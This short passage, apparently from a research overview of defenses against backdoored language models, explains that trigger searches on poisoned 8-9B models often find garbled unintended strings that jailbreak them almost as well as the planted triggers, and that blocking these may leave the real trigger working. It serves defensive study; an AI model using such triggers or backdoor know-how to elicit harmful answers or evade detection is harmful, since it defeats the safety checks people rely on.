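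A search can also find a string that works but isn't the one the attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports searches of backdoored models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the strings found were garbled and unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked almost as often as those triggers on 712 harmful questions. *Patronus* (2025) also found unintended triggers in backdoored models. An unintended trigger shows that the model is unsafe, but not necessarily that anyone poisoned it, because garbled text can sometimes make a clean model answer harmful requests too. Blocking that string could leave the attacker's trigger working.
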